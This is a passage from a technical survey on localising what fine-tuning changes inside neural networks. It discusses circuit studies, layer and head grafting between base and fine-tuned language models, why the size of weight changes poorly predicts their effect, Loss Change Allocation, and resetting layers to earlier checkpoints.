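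The researchers used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model. Some heads gather information about each part of the list, others detect and pass on the position of the right object, and a final group, the value fetchers, looks up the object at that position. They then ablated every head outside this circuit in the base model and in three fine-tuned versions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.14.

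| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added updates | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

In Goat, the original circuit alone did better than the whole base model. It accounted for 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning had added, and for 6 of the 16 in FLoat. The remaining gains required other heads. When the researchers searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads had the same functions as the original ones, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

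In the study's cross-model patching test, copying the outputs of the value fetcher heads into Llama-7B produced the whole improvement. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on position produced a substantial part of it.

These results concern where the task is computed. The researchers left all the MLPs running when they tested the 72 heads, and fine-tuning had changed the MLPs' weights too. The old circuit could have improved because its own weights changed, because the MLPs gave it better information, or both. Sun and colleagues' results make the MLP explanation worth testing, and researchers could start by grafting only the heads' weights into Llama-7B. The 72-head study covered one task and three fine-tuned models, and its authors said more cases would be needed to show whether the pattern is typical.

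### Later tests

Llama-7B could already do the box task fairly well, which is one reason to doubt that the pattern is general. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem that their base models did badly, including addition, least common multiples and number sequences. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and compared its circuits at successive checkpoints. In their analysis, a circuit consists of components, called nodes, and the connections that carry information between them, called edges.

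The nodes stayed much the same, but the edges changed at two to three times the rate. The researchers contrast this with the entity-tracking study, in which fine-tuning mainly added components to an existing circuit. They say fine-tuning reorganises the connections when the model has a lot to learn.

The contrast is weaker than it looks, because edges are likely to change more than nodes whatever the task. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its important edges does. If training replaced nine of a head's ten important edges, the circuit's edges would change substantially, but the head would still be counted as unchanged. The study also kept only the top 5 per cent of edges, so a small change in score could move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

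The starting circuits reproduced more than 77 per cent of the base model's performance on every task, but that performance was poor. A circuit that reproduces wrong answers is not an early version of the capability, even if it uses many of the same components. The edge scores multiply differences in activations by gradients, so they measure changes in how the model computes its answers but don't identify the weight changes that caused them.

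Evidence from indirect object identification is closer to the original finding. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning amplified the negative and backup name mover heads, which were already part of the circuit. After the researchers corrupted the mechanism and retrained the model, the relearned circuits reproduced 95 to 96 per cent of the model's performance.

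The kind of training may matter as well as the task. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared the circuits of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after several kinds of post-training for reasoning. Training on worked examples and distillation from a stronger model added many new attention heads to the circuits. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, added far fewer. These were spread across the layers, and some also appeared after the other kinds of training. Two models could therefore start from the same base model and gain the same skill, but rely on existing heads to different degrees.

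## Reasoning and domain training: size of weight change against its effect

Several studies from 2026 compared the size of internal changes with their effect on behaviour. Their results give little support for the assumption that a model acquires a new capability in the weights that change most during training. Looking for the largest changes is tempting because subtracting one set of weights from another takes almost no computation, while grafting components one at a time or searching for a circuit at every checkpoint takes a lot.

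### Even change, uneven effect

In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (May 2026), Zheng, Chambon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to solve programming-contest problems. They rewarded a model when its program passed a set of automatic tests. In some runs, the tests included very large inputs, which only efficient programs could process in time. In other runs, they kept only the tests with smaller inputs, so slow programs could also earn the reward. The runs started from the same model and used the same problems.

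The researchers compared the weights of two of the resulting models, each with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, numbered 0 to 63. The "strict" model had trained on the fuller tests and the "loose" model on the easier ones. To score a model, the researchers ran each of its programs on tests of increasing size and stopped at the first failure. They recorded a resource-limit failure, which they also call a timeout, if the program exceeded the time or memory limit, and a correctness failure if it crashed or gave a wrong answer.

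On hard problems, the two kinds of training changed how models failed more than how often they succeeded. In one set of runs, models trained on inputs of up to 1,000 characters had a timeout rate of 17.3 per cent and a correctness failure rate of 37.5 per cent, compared with 8.7 and 49.0 per cent for models trained on all the tests. A program that times out may also be incorrect, so Zheng and colleagues gave the slow programs 100 times as long and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. They reclassified 5 to 32 per cent of the timeouts as correctness failures, but the trade-off between timeouts and correctness failures remained.

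They measured the size of the difference between the two models layer by layer. With $\delta_l$ standing for the differences in all the weights of layer $l$, the layer's share of the total squared change is

$$\text{share}_l = \frac{\lVert \delta_l \rVert^2}{\sum_k \lVert \delta_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert \delta_l \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared differences. If all 64 layers differed equally, each share would be 1.56 per cent. The measured shares were close to that from layer 2 to layer 63. Only layers 0 and 1 were clearly lower, and layers 24 to 36 were slightly higher.

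To measure effects, the researchers built hybrids of the two models, which amounts to grafting whole layers:

1. **Stitching:** they chose a cutpoint $k$, took layers 0 to $k-1$ from the strict model and took the remaining layers from the loose one. A cutpoint of 0 gives the loose model and 64 gives the strict model. In between, they tried 16, 24, 32 and 48.
2. **Reverse stitching:** they repeated this with the early layers from the loose model and the late layers from the strict one.
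3. **Block swaps:** they replaced only a block in the middle of one model with the same layers from the other, in both directions.

A hybrid cut at layer 16 differed by fewer than six timeouts from the model that supplied its later layers, and one cut at layer 48 differed by fewer than six from the model that supplied its earlier layers. The weight changes in the first and last quarters of the network therefore had almost no effect on timeouts, although they made up about half of the squared change. Swapping layers 16 to 47 reproduced the whole difference in timeouts between the two original models or slightly exceeded it. Swapping only layers 24 to 31, an eighth of the network, produced roughly half of it.

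Mixing layers from two models can damage both, but that is unlikely to explain these results. All the hybrids solved between 32.8 and 37.4 per cent of the hard problems and showed the same trade-off between timeouts and correctness failures as the trained models. The researchers swapped no other block of eight layers on its own, which is a weakness of the experiment. Another block in the middle might have had a similar effect, since the effects of separate blocks need not add up to the total.

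The experiment also compares two sibling models rather than one model before and after training. Subtracting one model from the other cancels any change that both training runs made. So the middle layers are where the models acquired their different tendencies to write slow or efficient programs, but the result doesn't show where either model learned to program.

### Reasoning grafts in six sets of models

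The profile is so even that the shortcut is almost uninformative. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the shortcut more directly in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*. They grafted layers from where the weights had changed most and compared the result with that of a graft chosen in another way.

They used six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set contained a base model, an instruction-tuned version and a version trained to reason at length. To choose a region, they compared the base and reasoning models as follows:

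1. They recorded activations at 11 points in every layer while each model read the same 87 mathematics problems.
2. For every pair of recording points in a model, they calculated how similarly the activations represented the same tokens.
3. They used a method from brain imaging, diffusion-map embedding, to turn this table of similarities into coordinates, so that points with similar relationships to the rest of the network had similar coordinates.
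4. They aligned the two models' coordinates, averaged the main one within each layer and measured how far each layer had moved between the models.
5. They smoothed the results and selected the longest run of neighbouring layers that had moved at least 70 per cent as far as the peak. For the Llama model they raised the threshold to 85 per cent, because the usual one selected nearly half the layers.

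The selected regions covered 15 to 35 per cent of the layers. The researchers also measured how much each layer's weights had changed relative to their original size. The two measures were essentially unrelated, with a median rank correlation of −0.014 over 12 comparisons, half of which involved the instruction-tuned models.

They then copied all the weights in the selected region from the reasoning model into the instruction-tuned one. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems. It rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder test for school students, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell slightly in two of the six models.

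Grafts of the same width that missed the region lowered accuracy on average, and the average result improved as the overlap with the region increased. Grafts of the region did better than the average of grafts at other positions in all 18 combinations of model and test, although the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in ten of them. They also did better in all 18 than equally wide grafts around the peak of weight change.

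This is direct evidence against the shortcut, but it is weaker than 18 out of 18 makes it seem, because the comparisons involve only six grafted regions, each tested three times. Weight change also had no pronounced peaks that matched the selected regions, so the highest point may have been a fairly arbitrary place to put a graft.

When Lee and colleagues used the 2025 AIME problems to choose the regions, none overlapped the original ones, and only one of the six did better on those problems than the average of three random alternatives. They suggest that the method works better with problems the models can already solve. The regions may therefore be good places to graft without being the only places where the models acquired their reasoning.

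A graft can also lower accuracy by making the model fail problems it used to solve, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the donor's weights in those layers contained nothing useful. Models with region grafts still solved 91.9 per cent of the problems that the instruction-tuned models had solved, and 18.1 per cent of those they hadn't. For grafts elsewhere, the figures were 82.2 and 10.0 per cent. Some of these changes would happen without a graft, because the models' output is partly random. But models with grafts elsewhere did solve new problems, and their accuracy fell overall because they failed a larger number of old ones.

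A similar experiment with a medical model shows that weight changes can be sufficient for most of a gain without being necessary for it. The researchers used the same method to select layers 13 to 18 of UltraMedical, a specialised version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Copying these layers into the general model raised its accuracy on medical examination questions from 63.2 to 69.6 per cent, about two thirds of the way to UltraMedical's 73.0 per cent. Replacing the same layers in UltraMedical with the general model's did not lower its accuracy, which was then 73.8 per cent. In the notation used earlier, $G$ was large and $R$ was about zero. The changes in UltraMedical's other layers were enough to maintain its score, so the model had not acquired the capability in these six layers alone.

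### A medical update in 319 matrices

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (August 2026) audited medical training in more detail. It mainly compares Gemma-3-4B-IT, a general model, with MedGemma-4B-IT, a medical model developed from it. MedGemma answered 58.2 per cent of 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions correctly and Gemma 49.8 per cent, a gain of about 153 questions.

The researchers matched 319 weight matrices between the models, 238 from the part that processes text and 81 from the part that processes images. For each matrix, they calculated the total size of the change, its size relative to the original matrix, the typical change per weight, and whether the change was concentrated in a few directions. The behavioural tests covered only the 238 text matrices because all the questions were text.

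The MLP matrices changed more in total than the attention matrices, but the attention weights changed more on average. The MLP matrices contain 83.3 per cent of the parameters in the text part of the model and accounted for 65.0 per cent of the squared change. The attention matrices contain only 16.7 per cent of the parameters but accounted for the other 35.0 per cent.

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* therefore treats these measurements only as a guide to what to test. They describe the update but don't show that any part of it causes the medical gain. A large group of weights can also appear to explain the gain simply because it contains most of the update.

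To separate these possibilities, the researchers added parts of the update to the general model and measured the fraction of the medical gain that each part produced. They compared the MLP matrices with random selections from the same update, matched for number of parameters, squared change or number of matrices, with ten selections for each type of match. They repeated the experiment on a second pair, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. In the table, 0 is the general model's score and 1 is the specialist's.

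| Part of the update added | Gemma pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| All text matrices | 0.974 | 1.183 |
| MLP matrices only | 0.699 | 1.024 |
| Random, same number of parameters | 0.814 | 1.115 |
| Random, same squared change | 0.563 | 1.098 |
| Random, same number of matrices | 0.437 | 0.680 |

The random selections with as many parameters as the MLPs did better than the MLPs in both pairs. The paper concludes that the MLPs are the strongest broad group but not the only location of the gain.

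That conclusion is reasonable, but the parameter-matched selections overlap with the MLPs. In the Gemma pair, attention has only 16.7 per cent of the parameters, so a random selection with 83.3 per cent must include at least four fifths of the MLP parameters. Its higher score shows that replacing some MLP changes with attention changes can help, so attention must contribute something, but it doesn't show that the MLP changes are unimportant.

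The selections matched for squared change are a better test of whether size alone explains the result. In the Gemma pair, they scored well below the MLPs, which suggests that the type of component matters. In the Qwen pair, they scored slightly above the MLPs, but the evidence from that pair is weaker, partly because its medical gain was only about 82 questions. Adding only the MLP changes to the general model should also produce the same model as removing the attention changes from the specialist, but for Qwen the paper reports scores of 1.024 and 0.756 and doesn't explain the gap. In the Gemma pair, both scores are 0.699.

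### Changes in attention patterns

Researchers can look for the largest changes in activations instead of weights. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, September 2026) compared changes in attention patterns with the importance of connections inside the fine-tuned model. An attention pattern records how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The study measured how much fine-tuning changed each head's pattern, then averaged the results within each layer.

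To measure importance, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching many connections without patching each one separately. Let $x$ be a normal prompt and $x'$ a corrupted one, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. The score of an edge, or connection, from component $u$ to a later component $v$ is

$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \mathbb{E}_x\left[ \nabla_{a_v} m(x) \cdot \Delta a_v \right] \right|$$

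Here $\Delta a_v$ is the change in $v$'s input when $u$ has its corrupted output, and the gradient $\nabla_{a_v} m(x)$ is the sensitivity of the model's score to that input. If corrupting $u$ changes one number in $v$'s input by 0.4 and the sensitivity is 0.5, the edge scores 0.2. Like Sun and colleagues' estimate, this is a linear approximation, but it multiplies the gradient by a change in activations instead of a change in weights.

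Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B to judge sentiment, answer questions about a passage and translate English into French, using two datasets for each task. They added up the scores of the 400 most important edges in each layer. These scores were concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention were, and the layers that changed most were often not the most important. They describe the two measures as "only weakly correlated" but give no coefficient for this correlation.

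The importance scores were checked by patching edges directly. In 12 combinations of model and task, patching the top 400 edges lowered performance by 79 to 86 per cent, compared with 44 to 67 per cent for 400 random edges. The method therefore found edges that mattered more than most, although the random edges also mattered a great deal.

A weak relation is not very surprising, because the two methods measure different things. Edge attribution patching identifies the connections the fine-tuned model uses to compute its answer, many of which may have worked the same way before fine-tuning. An unchanged component can be essential, as E was in the four-component network. The measure of attention change also leaves out the MLPs, whose connections count towards the importance scores. A head's attention pattern can also change only because its input changed. The study is therefore evidence against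 using changes in attention to find where a model computes its answers, but it doesn't test whether large weight changes show where the model acquired a capability.

### Why size and effect separate

For a small weight change $\delta$, the effect on a score $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx g \cdot \delta = \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and $\varphi$ is the angle between $g$ and the change. The size $\lVert \delta \rVert$ is only one of three factors.

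The cosine measures whether the change is in a direction that matters for the score. If it is zero, even a large change has no effect, to this approximation. A cosine close to zero can easily occur in a network with many weights. With a billion weights, a change in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. Training doesn't move weights at random, but much of the movement may serve purposes other than raising this score.

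In an extreme case from the medical audit, the attention heads' query matrices changed by about 2.5 times their original size when the image and text parts of the model were measured together, but by only 0.37 times in the text part alone. Most of the apparent change was therefore in image-processing weights, which the model doesn't use to answer a text question.

Changes that don't affect one score may still affect another. Most of Lee and colleagues' reasoning models were also much better at recalling facts than the instruction-tuned ones, but the region grafts transferred little of this advantage. The changes that improved recall may have been outside the region.

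The length of the gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, measures how strongly the rest of the network responds to a change in a layer's output. Suppose training changes one layer's output by 0.01 and later layers multiply that change by 200. The score then changes by 2. If training changes another layer's output by 1 and later layers multiply that change by 0.5, the score changes by only 0.5. Common optimisers such as AdamW can make these differences harder to see from the size of the weight changes. They divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients.

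The approximation itself fails when a change crosses a threshold, as it did for the switch weight $u$ in the four-component network.

Finally, the effect of changing several weights together need not equal the sum of the effects of changing each one alone. The audit of the Qwen pair measured this for the three kinds of MLP matrix. The gate and up matrices contain the incoming weights, and the down matrix contains the outgoing weights. The last two columns use the same scale as the earlier table.

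| Matrices | Share of squared change | Gain when added alone | Gain lost when left out of the full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 30.6% | 0.366 | 0.037 |
| Up | 29.0% | 0.439 | 0.000 |
| Down | 28.2% | 0.512 | 0.024 |

The matrices with the largest change had the smallest effect when added alone, although the differences are only a few questions and could be due to chance. The down matrices alone produced about half of the specialist's gain, but leaving them out of the full update removed almost none of it (last column). The three separate gains sum to 1.317, whereas adding all three kinds together gave 1.024. If the lower score of 0.756 for that model is the right one, the gap is even larger. The improvements from the three kinds seem to overlap partly, so no single number describes how much of the capability each kind contains.

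### When size is a useful first screen

One use of size is completely reliable. As in Chang and colleagues' injection test, researchers can rule out any weight that training left unchanged.

Size is also informative when researchers compare different amounts of the same change. Zheng and colleagues multiplied the whole difference between their loose and strict models by a number $\alpha$:

$$\theta_\alpha = \theta_{\text{loose}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{strict}} - \theta_{\text{loose}})$$

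As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, timeouts fell smoothly. They kept falling beyond 1, where the model produced fewer slow programs than the strict model did. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from $\alpha = -0.5$ to $1.5$. At more extreme values, the models often ran out of tokens before giving a valid answer. In the Gemma pair, half of the medical update produced 86 per cent of the gain, so the effect also grew with the size of the update, but not in proportion.

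The size of the weight change in each part of a network can help researchers decide which parts to test first, especially if the change is concentrated in a few places. Panigrahi and colleagues used size this way to choose the starting mask for their search. Researchers also need to measure size to design fair controls, as in the medical audit.

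## Following individual weights through training

A gradient taken at the starting weights can misjudge the effect of a large weight change, because the gradient changes as the weights move. Training makes its large changes in many small steps, so a researcher who records each weight's gradient and movement at every step can add up the small effects and give each weight its share of the total. Grafting, by contrast, uses only the weights at the start and end of the chosen stretch of training.

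### Dividing the loss among the weights

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, named this method Loss Change Allocation. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and let training move the weights along a path $C$ from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_T$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change in loss is the integral of the gradient along that path:

$$L(\theta_T) - L(\theta_0) = \int_C \nabla L(\theta) \cdot d\theta = \sum_i \int_C \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\, d\theta_i$$

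The second equality holds because a dot product is a sum with one term for each weight. The term for weight $i$ is that weight's credit. For a single training step $t$, it is approximately

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big)$$

If a weight has a gradient of −0.2 and rises by 0.01, its credit for the step is −0.2 × 0.01 = −0.002, so its movement lowered the loss by about 0.002. Lan and colleagues describe a weight with negative credit as helping and one with positive credit as hurting. A weight's credit is zero for any step in which it doesn't move or its gradient is zero. Researchers can add up the credits over any stretch of training and over all the weights in a neuron or layer.

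The one-step formula needs a correction in practice because the gradient can change within a single training step. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the uncorrected credits overstated the total fall in loss by about 1,190 per cent. Lan and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient at the start of each step with an average of the gradients at its start, middle and end, weighted 1, 4 and 1. They divided a step further if the error was still too large. These changes reduced the total error for ResNet-20 to 0.03 per cent.

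The method can show where a capability was acquired if $L$ measures that capability. Lan and colleagues used the loss on the whole training set, so their credits cover everything the network learned. To study one capability, a researcher would still follow the path that ordinary training took, but calculate the gradients on inputs that test that capability.

### Two paths to the same weights

A network with two weights, $p$ and $q$, is enough to show what the credits mean. Let the loss be

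$$L(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q - 2)^2$$

and let training go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$. The loss falls from 2 to 0.125, a change of −1.875. The gradient is $p + q - 2$ for both weights.

On a straight path, $p = s$ and $q = 0.5s$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, so the gradient is $1.5s - 2$. The credits are

$$\text{credit}(p) = \int_0^1 (1.5s - 2)\,ds = -1.25 \qquad \text{credit}(q) = \int_0^1 (1.5s - 2)\,0.5\,ds = -0.625$$

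If $p$ makes its whole movement before $q$ starts, the credits are

$$\text{credit}(p) = \int_0^1 (p - 2)\,dp = -1.5 \qquad \text{credit}(q) = \int_0^{0.5} (q - 1)\,dq = -0.375$$

Both paths end at the same weights, and both pairs of credits sum to −1.875. But $q$ gets a third of the credit on the first path and a fifth on the second.

Grafting gives one number for each weight because it compares only the starting and final networks. Copying the final value of $p$ into the starting network lowers the loss by 1.5, to 0.5. Copying only $q$ lowers it by 0.875, to 1.125. We can also start from the final network and undo one change at a time.

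| Method | $p$ | $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, straight path | −1.25 | −0.625 | −1.875 |
| Credit, $p$ moves first | −1.5 | −0.375 | −1.875 |
| Credit, $q$ moves first | −1 | −0.875 | −1.875 |
| Graft one weight into the starting network | −1.5 | −0.875 | −2.375 |
| Undo one weight in the final network (sign reversed) | −1 | −0.375 | −1.375 |

The graft results add up to more than the total drop in loss because the effects of the two changes overlap. Each weight moves $p + q$ towards 2, so whichever moves first leaves less error for the other to remove. Both grafts include the overlap of 0.5, while the reverse tests leave it out. Loss Change Allocation includes it once and divides it between the weights according to the path taken in training. In this example, the weight that moves first gets the same figure as in its graft, and the one that moves last gets the same figure as in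 its reverse test.

The difference can be more extreme. Suppose $q$ rises from 0 to 1, $p$ rises from 0 to 1, and then $q$ returns to 0. The loss falls by 1.5 overall. The credit for $q$ is −1.5 for its rise and +0.5 for its return, or −1 in total, while the credit for $p$ is −0.5. Most of the credit goes to $q$, even though grafting it would do nothing because its value is the same in both networks.

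These results don't conflict. Grafting tests which weight differences are enough to produce the final behaviour, while the credits record how much the loss fell as each weight moved. A researcher with only the first and last checkpoints can do the grafts but can't recover the credits, because many paths connect the same two points. A correct total doesn't confirm that the researcher has followed the real path, because credits computed along a straight line between two distant checkpoints also add up exactly, even if training never passed along that line.

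### Weights and layers that raised the loss

Lan and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classified handwritten digits or photographs. In a typical step, barely more than half of the weights that had any effect helped. The share that helped averaged between 50 and 58 per cent, depending on the network and the optimiser, and was 50.7 per cent for ResNet-20 with ordinary gradient descent.

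Different weights helped lower the loss at different steps. Most weights helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the others. In ResNet-20, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. The network still learned because the negative credits slightly outweighed the positive ones, and a small number of very large credits made up much of the total. Weights can therefore contribute unequally even if each one helps in about half of the steps.

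Adding up the credits by layer showed that weight movements in ResNet-20's first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, consistently across ten runs. Movements in all the other layers lowered it.

Lan and colleagues retrained the network with one of the two layers frozen at its random starting values, to check whether it would do better without these movements. Freezing the first layer made little difference to the final loss, because other layers then did less to reduce it. Freezing the last layer lowered the loss on both the training and test images. The network still needs the frozen layer's output to classify images, so the experiment shows only that training didn't need to change the last layer.

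They attribute this to the last layer reacting too late. They trained the network with momentum, which mixes earlier gradients into each update, and with their setting the information in an update was nine steps old on average. When they reduced this delay for the last layer alone, its total credit changed from positive to negative, almost in proportion to the reduction. Neighbouring layers then helped training less, and some began to hurt it. A layer's credit therefore depends on the timing of the other layers as well as on what it learns.

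The pattern did not always hold. Every layer helped in two networks trained on handwritten digits, and changing the optimiser removed the effect from one of the photograph classifiers. Timing also did little to distinguish the layers. In the simplest network, learning often peaked at the same steps in all three layers, far more often than when the researchers shifted each layer's record by a step or two at random.

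### Forgetting, translation and recent language models

The same integral can locate a loss of capability. In *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Wiewel and Yang (2019) trained a small image classifier on one task and then on another. During the second stage, they calculated each weight's credit from the loss on the first task. The weights with positive credits are those whose changes made the network forget the first task.

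Wiewel and Yang compared three kinds of second task. When the second task used new images and a separate output layer, or rearranged the pixels of the old images, each layer's contribution to forgetting shrank from the first fully connected layer to the last, as did layer size. When the second task added new classes to the same output layer, the last layers contributed most, although they were the smallest. Which weights lose a capability can therefore depend on what the network learns next as well as on where it acquired the capability. Wiewel and Yang used only one architecture and warn that the results may depend on it.

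They also argue that comparing the loss at the two endpoints can describe only the network as a whole, while the path integral can describe single weights. That is true if researchers measure only those two losses. Researchers could also test single weights by grafting them between the endpoints, but the results would not add up to the total change in loss.

The main obstacle to using the method on larger models was the amount of computation, because it needs the gradient on the whole dataset at every step. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, estimated that gradient from small random batches while training a translation transformer. On 10,000 sentences, where they could also do the full calculation, the estimated and full versions ranked the parts of the network in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.905.

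The last layers of the encoder, which reads the source sentence, and of the decoder, which writes the translation, received more credit than most other layers. The word embeddings received very little, most of it for frequent words. Zhu and colleagues divided each group's credit by its number of weights, so a large group such as the embeddings could have a low average and still contribute a fair amount in total. Their published formula is also the uncorrected one, which had greatly overstated the fall in loss for ResNet-20. Their check on the random batches covered only the sampling, so it doesn't rule out that error.

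Recent work on language models has used related calculations. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) follows models of 14 to 472 million parameters and splits each step's approximate effect on the loss into the size of the update, the size of the gradient and the cosine of the angle between them. It does this for the whole model, so it shows when learning slowed but not which weights were responsible. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) divides the change in loss on a chosen text by both training example and layer, and splits each share into similar factors. In principle, this could show that one passage in the training data lowered the loss on a test sentence mainly by changing one layer.

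### Resetting one layer

A less demanding test of training history needs only a few checkpoints. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer of a fully trained image classifier to its values from an earlier checkpoint, left the other layers unchanged, and measured the error without retraining. This applies the reverse graft, $R$, to a whole layer. It tests where a capability was acquired between the earlier checkpoint and the end of training.

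"Are All Layers Created Equal?" calls a layer "ambient" if resetting its weights to their values from before training makes almost no difference to the network's performance, and "critical" if the reset does serious harm. In a simple network with three hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. The others could go back to their initial random values. How far a layer's weights had moved during training did not clearly predict whether the layer was critical.

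An ambient layer may still take part in the computation. When the researchers gave any layer of the same network new random values instead of its starting values, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The network did not need the changes that training had made to its ambient layers, but it still needed those layers to process the image, and the rest of the network had adapted to their particular starting values.

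The table shows test errors, in per cent, for two larger classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a harder set of photographs. The networks consist of residual blocks, groups of layers that add their output to a running total, as a transformer's layers do. The last three columns leave out the first block of each stage, which was often critical.

| Network and task | Normal training | One block reset (average) | All these blocks frozen from the start | All these blocks removed |
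|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

Resetting a single block did less damage in the deeper network, which spreads the computation over more blocks. In the last row, training never changed the frozen blocks, but the network made fewer errors with them than without them, so a block can contribute to the computation without having acquired anything in training. Random blocks do not always help, however, since ResNet-50 did worse with them than without them.

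A layer may have learned something even if resetting it does no harm, because the changes in other layers may make up for the loss. Zhang and colleagues found that resetting all the ambient layers of ResNet-152 together gave poor results, although each reset had been harmless alone. With a different grouping, they could reset about half of the layers at once with much less damage.

The result also depends on when in training researchers run the test. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) repeated the test on speech-recognition models at several points in training, using fresh random values. Early on, ambient layers were scattered through the model, and the division between ambient and critical layers became clear only later. Larger models had more ambient layers.

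### A head moved between checkpoints

Resetting moves old weights into a finished model. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) instead moved the later weights of single attention heads into earlier checkpoints of three Pythia models, to explain why the models got worse at a task before they got better.

The task was again indirect object identification, with "Mary" as the correct name and "John" as the repeated one. Dahiya and Blondin counted how often the model scored the correct name above the repeated one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The 160-million-parameter model started near that level, fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100 per cent. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling. All nine additional training runs they examined had the same dip, to an average of 27.7 per cent.

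At the lowest point, which they call the floor, the model's most likely next word was neither name on 98.7 per cent of prompts. The dip therefore reflects which of two unlikely names the model preferred, not what it would have written.

The researchers attribute this to two mechanisms that developed at different times. At the floor, some heads already copied the repeated name to the output. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the preference for the correct name improved in every model. Changing the name at its first mention also changed which name these heads supported. The head that would later suppress the repeated name was still almost inactive. In the smallest model, it gave the second "John" 0.9 per cent of its attention at the floor, 85 per cent a thousand steps later and 93 per cent at the end of training.

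The same activation could therefore have opposite effects at different checkpoints. Replacing the residual stream at the second "John" with the stream from a prompt without the repetition raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the floor checkpoint and lowered it by 4.12 in the finished model. Researchers need to specify the checkpoint when they claim that a model computes something in a particular place, even if the test and prompts stay the same.

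To find out whether the suppressing head had learned something that would help the floor model, Dahiya and Blondin moved it back in two ways. In an activation graft, which is activation patching between checkpoints, they copied the head's output from the finished model into the floor model. In a parameter transplant, they copied the head's query, key, value and output weights, together with its own biases, into the floor model, which then ran normally. If $f$ is what the head computes and $s$ is the input it receives, the two operations supply

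$$\text{activation graft: } f_{\text{final}}(s_{\text{final}}) \qquad \text{parameter transplant: } f_{\text{final}}(s_{\text{floor}})$$

The table gives the transplant results. Its last two columns show how much of the improvement from the floor to the end of training each intervention produced.

| Model | Logit difference at the floor | After the transplant | Gain from the suppressing head | Gain from eight other heads |
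|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | −0.753 | 0.849 | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| Pythia 410M | −0.702 | 1.876 | 67.9% | 10.7% |
| Pythia 1B | −0.543 | 0.984 | 40.5% | 5.9% |

The control in the last column used eight randomly chosen heads, excluding the suppressing head and the 20 heads that most directly promoted the correct name. It gave the floor model eight times as many mature heads as importing the suppressing head alone, but produced a much smaller gain. Importing later weights is therefore not enough to produce the gain. But because of those exclusions, the control can't show that the suppressing head is the only one whose weights would help. In the 410M model, adding the weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the gain from 67.9 to 88.1 per cent.

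The control for the activation graft was a single head whose output was about the same size. In the 160M model, copying the suppressing head's output raised the logit difference by 0.583, compared with 0.013 for the control head. In the 410M model, copying the suppressing head's output raised the difference by 0.752, while copying the control head's output lowered it by 0.351.

Both operations helped, but only the transplant shows that the head's own weights had learned something useful. The head's output, like the activations that Sun and colleagues copied, also depends on earlier layers. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of the finished 160M model's first MLP with its output on a prompt without the repetition, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93 to 68 per cent. An activation graft could therefore succeed because training had improved the head's input, even if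 the head's weights had stayed the same. In the transplant, the floor model supplies the input, so the improvement must come from the head's changed weights. The floor model must also have already provided enough information for those weights to use.

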